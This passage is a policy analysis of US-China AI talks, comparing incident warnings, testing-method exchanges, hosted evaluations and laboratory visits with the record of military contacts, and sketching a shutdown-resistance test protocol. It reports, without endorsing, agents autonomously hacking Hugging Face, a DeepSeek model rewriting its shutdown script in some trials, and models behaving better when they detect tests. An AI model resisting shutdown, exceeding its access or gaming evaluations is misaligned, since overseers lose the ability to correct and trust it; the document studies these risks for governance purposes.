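The governments differ more over where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants global rules. At a foreign ministry briefing on September 28, a foreign reporter said that China had long favored a broad, multilateral approach, but that the new arrangement looked more like the narrow American one. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position (Sputnik). The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly, but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing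 AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China evidently hopes the bilateral talks will contribute to global rules, which Kratsios wants to prevent.

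Both governments also say they want reciprocity. Wang defined it after the summit as equal sovereignty, equal attention to each side's concerns, and cooperation that "develops in a balanced manner" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). This definition is mostly about status, and a government could satisfy most of it without disclosing as much as the other side had. Wang added that on AI the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". He was probably complaining about American limits on chip sales to China at least as much as inviting openness.

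### What happened in November

Bessent described the US plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they check advanced models for dangers before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He also said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

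A Chinese list of topics had appeared earlier in the autumn. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two countries would take up specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *What China and the US Will Discuss on AI in November* (the title is in Chinese) suggested three topics:

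- how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how soon and in what detail
- how to give China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard

Both lists include incident reporting. Only Bessent's includes testing before release, though the two sides would need some shared idea of what counts as a major risk before they could usefully compare tests for it.

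Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In the official Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or model testing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but gave no terms.

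The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Xi's remark about human control is consistent with this but much vaguer. Bessent is the only source for the more specific terms, just as Defense Secretary Gates was the only source in 2011 for General Jing's promise to visit Nebraska, which Jing is not known to have kept. More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen, 2026).

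It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place, or whether the governments counted the Shenzhen meeting as that round. On November 24, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Five ways to share information about AI

Warnings and talks are the least revealing ways for the two countries to share information about AI. *Hosted evaluations* and *laboratory visits*, the proposals that have led people to re-examine the record of military exchanges, would reveal more. In a hosted evaluation, foreign examiners test a model on the premises of its developer or the host government, and on the host's terms. In a laboratory visit, foreign experts go to a developer's workplace to see how it builds, tests and protects its models, but they do not necessarily test one themselves.

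The table lists the options roughly from least to most revealing. The order could change in practice, because a host could show laboratory visitors only slides in a conference room.

| Option | What the other side could learn | Who has raised it | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That something went wrong, plus whatever the sender adds | The US government, in September | Both governments agreed to a channel |
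| Exchange of testing methods | How the other side looks for dangers | Bessent and several American experts | China has agreed to discuss risks in general |
| Parallel tests of published models | How good the other side's testers are | Not in the announced terms of the talks | None announced |
| Hosted evaluation of unreleased models | What a rival's next model can do | A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for something similar | None announced; Anthropic refused |
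| Laboratory visits | Research methods, security and staff | Not in the announced terms of the talks | None announced |

### Incident warnings

In July about 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If similar agents broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might suspect an American attack, and a quick call from Washington could correct them. Washington would also be disclosing that an American company had lost control of its agents.

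It is still unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

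Chinese experts have mostly asked for clear rules. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wants the two governments to name the responsible departments and specify which incidents require notice. Sun's colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other (China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian went further, calling for some response when a government fails to report.

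In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, an American specialist at Brookings, recommended starting with "selective sharing", in which each side volunteers limited information about incidents, some of it already public. He thought this more practical than first negotiating what each side must disclose. In the military disputes, Americans usually wanted firmer disclosure requirements, while Chinese officers wanted to choose what to disclose. These views on AI dialogue come from a few commentators, and the Chinese government has not published its own terms.

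Sun also told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable. Luo Yuan, by contrast, had argued that military disclosure would achieve little without trust. Sun's view is more plausible for warnings, because a government that receives one can often check it against activity on its own networks.

It is harder to say whether anyone would send a warning. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the two countries could easily set up a notification system but might not use it effectively. Lim and Kok also noted that the plan leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap, because a company will usually know about an accident with its model before its government does, and may prefer to keep quiet.

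### Testing methods and published models

Chinese and American experts could compare how they test models without sharing the models themselves. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave examples at Brookings in October: how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, how to test one that may behave differently when it detects a test, and how to build a closed environment that really contains it. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

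They also want to keep bargaining out of it, and adopt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country shares what it knows and improves its own safeguards whatever the other does. RAND gave similar advice about military visits when it recommended removing reciprocity as an issue. The advice is stronger for AI because Americans gain if a Chinese company gets better at containing a dangerous model, while the US Air Force gained nothing if Chinese pilots learned from what it showed them. Some methods are riskier to share, however, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may also show people how to get that help.

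Other Americans want the talks to do more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would somewhat constrain China's development of AI and modestly constrain American capabilities. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at Brookings that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

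China has not publicly responded in detail to Bessent's plan for exchanging testing methods. The Chinese press has shown some interest in the subject. In *What Should China and the US Discuss Next in Their AI Dialogue?* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China has had fewer chances than American allies to compare methods, because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024 to share them, did not include China.

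A parallel test would go one step beyond comparing methods. Each side would run the same tests on the same published model, in its own country, and compare the results. Sheehan's "parallel" action doesn't require a shared test. The obvious candidates are *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Almost all Chinese models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so American testers can already examine them without China's permission. Chinese testers can do the same only with the American models that companies have published, which do not include Mythos.

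On this measure the weaker side has been more open than the stronger one, which is the opposite of what the Chinese argument about military transparency would suggest. Chinese companies publish their models partly to win users at home and abroad. Chinese experts such as Zhou Bo also present open models as a benefit to poorer countries. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its companies. But outsiders can learn little from a published model about the models a company has not released, or about what the PLA does with AI.

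### Unreleased models and laboratories

Neither government's announcement of the September agreement mentions hosted evaluations or laboratory visits, and neither do the reports of Bessent's speech or the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting. When Bessent spoke of testing models "before their release," he was talking about exchanging methods, not offering to let Chinese examiners in.

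The Chinese think tank's request to Anthropic is the closest known case, though the think tank asked for access to an American model without offering a Chinese one in return. American policy has since made such access harder. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with stronger safeguards. By mid-July it had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions might use the latest American models to defend their networks, but they want to keep such access off the agenda. Another analyst, Paul Triolo, called the subject "politically radioactive".

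The dispute over copying makes hosted evaluation even harder. Examiners learn about a model by asking it many questions and recording the answers, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying models in much the same way. A host could limit the number of questions or keep the answers on its own computers, but the examiners would then learn less.

American officials also want to protect a shrinking lead. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 9 percent in May. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Lim and Kok write that China has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up.

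Section 1201 would not apply to a visit by civilian Chinese experts to an American AI company, because it covers only contacts between American forces and the PLA. But the company would have to agree, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems unlikely to. In a September essay calling for slower AI development to improve safety, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

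## What the military record predicts for hosted AI evaluations and laboratory visits

Neither government has announced a hosted evaluation of an unreleased AI model or an official laboratory visit, so the history of their military contacts is the best guide to how one might go. That history suggests six predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence from military contacts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
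| China accepts warning lines and shared procedures before it discloses what its models can do | A hotline in 2007 and encounter rules in 2014, but still no warhead total | China shares test results for an unreleased model before the incident channel works |
| The first hosted event is a scripted briefing at a site the host chooses, without sensitive figures | Slides at the missile force's headquarters in 2005 and 2007 | At the first event, the guests choose the tests and leave with the scores |
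| Officials accept a return visit in principle but set no date | General Jing's trip to Nebraska, which he is not known to have made | The return visit takes place within a year |
| China stops access after a shock over Taiwan or export controls | Suspensions over Taiwan in 2008, 2010, 2011, 2022 and 2024 | An evaluation goes ahead on time after a large arms sale or new chip controls |
| American limits on Chinese visitors become a Chinese grievance | Complaints about Section 1201 | Chinese visitors see less than American ones did, and no official or state outlet complains |
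| China displays more as its models catch up, but doesn't necessarily disclose more | Parades in 2009 and 2025; plutonium reports that stopped after 2017 | Chinese developers draw level and show off less, or publish their best models and full safety tests |

These predictions rest on very few cases. Only four American delegations are recorded as having visited the missile headquarters, and only one Chinese commander had a standing invitation to Nebraska. The cases aren't independent, because a single PLA office arranged most of them. None involved a private company. Even one event from the right-hand column would be good reason to doubt the prediction beside it.

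### Early signs from the AI talks

China agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, before either government had said anything official about testing the other's models. This fits the prediction about warning lines but supports it only weakly, because the United States proposed the channel and may have started with the easiest item. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua reported only that the same talks had covered issues relating to AI.

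China may also agree to a warning line and then not answer it. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), she thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans until the leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Other experts in the same article warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether an AI malfunction was an attack.

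A scripted first event is likely, partly because the Chinese officials who could arrange one have little power over the models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that China's foreign ministry has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the institutions that manage AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of research bodies meant to talk to foreign safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main job in 2025 was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem set up to test models itself.

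One of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, does run tests for extreme risks and would be a natural host. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American company Anthropic, called the laboratory's results similar to Anthropic's. An American laboratory would probably start with slides too, so a scripted first event would reveal little about China in particular. Seeing whether a second event went further would be more informative.

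The prediction about return visits is the weakest. It relies mainly on General Jing, and the aircraft carrier tours are a good counterexample, since China returned an American visit within seven months. The roles may also be reversed in AI. Chinese experts have more to learn from American laboratories than the other way round, so the Americans may be the ones who welcome a visit in principle and never set a date.

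China has often suspended contacts over Taiwan, but there is no military precedent for a suspension over export controls, and recent evidence is against one. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the September talks. In November, Xi met Trump three days after new American chip restrictions. Taiwan is a better test of the prediction that China would suspend laboratory visits over political disputes. If Trump approved the $14 billion arms package he had put on hold and a planned visit still went ahead, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

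China already has a grievance about access. Chinese officials question why Anthropic won't let China use its Mythos model for normal purposes, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). In late August Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said that for serious talks to happen, the United States had to prove that its own companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

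The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) replies that the United States has largely met this condition, because American models face more federal restrictions than Chinese open models do and an Illinois law will require independent audits of advanced models from January 2028. That may not settle the matter for China. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, accepts exchanges on how to evaluate models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States alone defines. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects this and similar views. Like the complaints about Section 1201, these objections have some basis, and they also give China a ready explanation for refusing to grant access itself.

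### What Chinese companies already publish

An important difference between Chinese AI companies and the PLA is that foreigners can test the companies' open-weight models without asking permission. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that this requires no "blind trust". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing office, has tested DeepSeek's models. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that American and British government testers found recent Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber ability.

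This complicates the argument that openness hurts the weaker side. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. By publishing their models, Chinese companies let a rival government measure their weakness, which the PLA tries to prevent. Yet the companies seem to have gained from publishing. Webster lists publicity, investment and talent among the benefits. Chinese companies are also short of chips, and customers who run a downloaded model on their own machines don't use the developer's computing power.

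But an enemy can destroy a small missile force if it knows where the missiles are, and it can do much less with the knowledge that a published model is seven months behind. The counterexample therefore refutes the broad claim that openness always harms the weaker side more, but not the narrower claim that a weak state should hide what an enemy could use to disarm it. It also gives no information about how the PLA uses AI.

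What Chinese companies do as they catch up is more revealing. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published rules for deciding when to release a model's weights. DeepSeek will compare each new model with rival models on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

| How the model compares in an area of danger | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
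|---|---|
| Weaker than the best downloadable model | Standard procedures |
| Level with or better than the best downloadable model, but behind the leading closed ones | Safeguards, tests without the company's filters, and approval by its ethics committee |
| Level with or better than the leading closed models | An analysis showing a margin of safety below critical thresholds, and the committee's approval |

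DeepSeek's rules make it less open as it catches up, the opposite of what we would expect if weakness were the reason for its secrecy. It cites danger instead, which is a good reason, because the filters on DeepSeek's own service do not come with a downloaded model. An American company worried about the same dangers might adopt similar rules.

The Chinese government also seems to be considering national advantage. Its officials discussed with Alibaba and other companies restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public and would simplify licenses for open-source exports. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models,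 advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft is aimed at top-ranked models and advanced agents.

Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said China used to rely on imported technology but now exports it too, so it needs the controls to keep core technologies from leaking out. Americans who want to protect their country's lead make much the same argument.

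Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control over open models. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column, interprets the October proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of models but is not doing so now. If the restrictions tighten, secrecy in AI will have depended more on the value of what a developer has than on the developer's weakness. Companies would publish what their rivals can already match and keep the rest secret, while still advertising it.

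Hosted evaluations would then become more useful, because foreign testers could otherwise use the best Chinese models only through the developer's service, with its filters on. In November 2026 the safety organization Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the filters and 12 percent with them.

### How a laboratory differs from a military base

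A defense secretary can order an air base to receive visitors, but American AI laboratories belong to companies. Asia Society notes that even CAISI tests their models under voluntary agreements. These companies also keep secrets from each other, so Anthropic might worry that what it showed a Chinese delegation would reach OpenAI. But the chemical weapons inspections in China show that commercial secrets need not rule out inspection.

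Visitors can also copy more from a laboratory than from a base. After a Chinese officer toured an American carrier, China's navy still needed years of practice to run one, but a researcher who learns which of several training methods worked can try it the next week. The American lead may be only about seven months. Even Singer, who favors talks on testing, would bar each side from explaining how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data.

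Washington may therefore be the more reluctant host, although Americans usually complain that the PLA is. In the Chinese argument, a strong country gains from disclosure because disclosure deters rivals. An American AI company gains little deterrence by showing how it trains a model, and could lose part of its lead. Anthropic recently made its models harder to study from outside, after reporting industrial-scale attempts to extract their reasoning. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that the company stopped users from altering the history of a conversation. Foreign examiners would also want to see the models' reasoning, to find out why a model had misbehaved.

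China has reasons for caution too. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that the United States learns from talks with China where China is succeeding and failing in AI. Without the talks, she said, Americans would be less able to understand and exploit China's vulnerabilities. Her argument closely matches the Chinese premise that disclosure shows a rival where to strike. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported her remarks in a Hong Kong newspaper that Chinese officials can easily read.

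The legal limits are different as well. Section 1201 covers only contacts between American forces and the PLA. Besides Chinese civilians' tours of American AI companies, it does not reach:

- American engineers who visit a Chinese company
- Chinese civilian officials who meet CAISI's staff at the Commerce Department
- meetings between private research groups, such as one in March 2026 between the US-based Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University, which China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* mentions

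Even a PLA scientist's visit to a private company would probably fall outside the section, unless American forces took part. The section might apply if the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department and helps assess advanced models, hosted a delegation that included PLA officers.

Export controls are the more serious obstacle for private laboratories. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The order applied even to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government eased the order within three weeks, but it had shown that it can cut off foreign access to a private laboratory's models very quickly.

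Findings from an AI evaluation are easier to check than those from a military visit. Guests who tour a headquarters can only report what their hosts told them, and General Jing's American visitors had no way to test what he said about missile safeguards. An AI evaluation produces a score, which another team can check by running the same tests on the same model. Examiners can test, for example, whether a model obeys an order to shut down, although a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

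### Whether arms control is a useful model

In arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanging missile data. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argues that China and the United States could likewise exchange methods for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

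*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the main powers have decades of experience in checking on adversaries. It adds that AI has an advantage over missiles in this respect, because cryptography may let one side prove a fact about a model remotely without revealing anything else. But it rejects bringing an adversary into a joint AI project, because of an "unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft".

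*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty with borrowed provisions. Its inspectors would have to protect commercial secrets, much as international nuclear inspectors do, and each country would also monitor the other by its own means. Chinese officers have long complained about American surveillance flights, and a Chinese official could similarly object that this monitoring favors the side with better intelligence.

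The main objection is that AI is much harder to count than missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. The paper concludes that the time for AI arms control may not have come and recommends confidence-building measures for now. Asia Society says an arms control framework may not work for testing and releasing models, because so much money depends on them. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines or limits on releases should come only after the two sides have some trust, if at all.

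MacCarthy (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in his own article, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published the same day. He proposes that authorized auditors test all models, including Chinese open ones, against common safety standards before release. He too would start by exchanging information.

These objections are stronger against limits on AI than against inspections of it. To enforce a limit, a government would have to find every model that broke it, including hidden ones. In a hosted evaluation, examiners only have to answer a question about a model the host provides. Chemical weapons inspections are a closer precedent than the missile treaties because they take place in commercial plants and don't require the plants to reveal most of their secrets.

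### A hosted evaluation that meets the conditions

China has accepted inspection when the obligations were equal, the procedure was fixed, China gained something, and its nuclear forces were barely exposed. An AI evaluation could meet similar conditions if it was limited to a narrow enough question.

Suppose a hosted evaluation tested whether an unreleased model would try to prevent its own shutdown. Both governments worry about losing control of AI, a count of such attempts reveals little about how a developer trained the model, and the tests don't teach anyone to build a weapon. The idea would also not be entirely unfamiliar in China, since an article in China Daily proposed joint exercises in which researchers probe advanced models under academic or multilateral auspices, with strict protection for intellectual property.

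The evaluation could run like this:

1. *Equal terms.* One Chinese and one American developer each volunteer an unreleased model, and both models face the same tests in the same week.
2. *Examiners.* Five specialists from countries that both governments accept, perhaps Singapore and Switzerland, run the tests. One Chinese and one American observer attend, and neither comes from the military or an intelligence agency.
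3. *Rehearsal.* Each side first runs practice tests at home on the same open-weight model. If their counts differ by more than chance would explain, they correct the procedure before anyone enters a laboratory.
4. *Tests.* The examiners bring 1,000 sealed tasks, such as sorting files while a scheduled shutdown approaches, and draw 200 at random on the day. The developer can reject a task only on grounds that both sides settled beforehand.
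5. *Access.* The model runs on the developer's computers, without an internet connection or outside filters. The examiners see a record of its commands, but not its weights, code or training data.
6. *Identification.* As the model loads, a program that both sides have checked computes a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model's file. The developer keeps a copy of the file.
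7. *Report.* The examiners publish the fingerprint and the number of shutdown attempts. The full records stay in a safe at the laboratory, and both sides review them together if anyone disputes the count.

China would get equal access to an American model, which a Chinese think tank requested from Anthropic but did not get. The Chinese developer would also have an evaluation result to show foreign customers. The procedure would not involve the PLA's use of AI.

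The result would help detect frequent misbehavior. A model that tried to prevent its shutdown 40 percent of the time, as DeepSeek's did in Concordia's unfiltered tests, would do so in about 80 of the 200 tasks. If the examiners counted no attempts, they could be fairly confident that the true rate on tasks like these was below 1.5 percent, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.985^200) of making no attempts in 200 tasks.

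The test would be much worse at finding rare misbehavior. A model that resisted shutdown once in 1,000 tasks would have an 82 percent chance of getting through all 200 without resisting. If people gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would resist about 1,000 times.

A clean result would also apply only to the file the examiners tested. The developer might have a more dangerous model in another building, or might train this one further before release, which would change its behavior and its fingerprint. The model might have recognized the tests. If the developer later published the tested version, anyone could check the fingerprint and run more tests, but under DeepSeek's new rules a model as good as its leading closed rivals might never be published.

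The American half might be harder to arrange. Under an order like the June 2026 one, the Singaporean and Swiss examiners could not use the American model without the US government's permission, even inside the company's building. China's draft controls cover deployment overseas, so they might not apply to a test in Shanghai where the model never leaves the developer's computers, though the Chinese government could forbid the test in other ways.

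The military record suggests that the two governments would agree to the rehearsal first, because it requires no access to either country's secrets, and would set no date for the laboratory tests. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, has already suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks. The rehearsal would be a small parallel exercise. If both governments instead accepted the whole procedure for their first hosted event, the prediction of a scripted briefing would be wrong.
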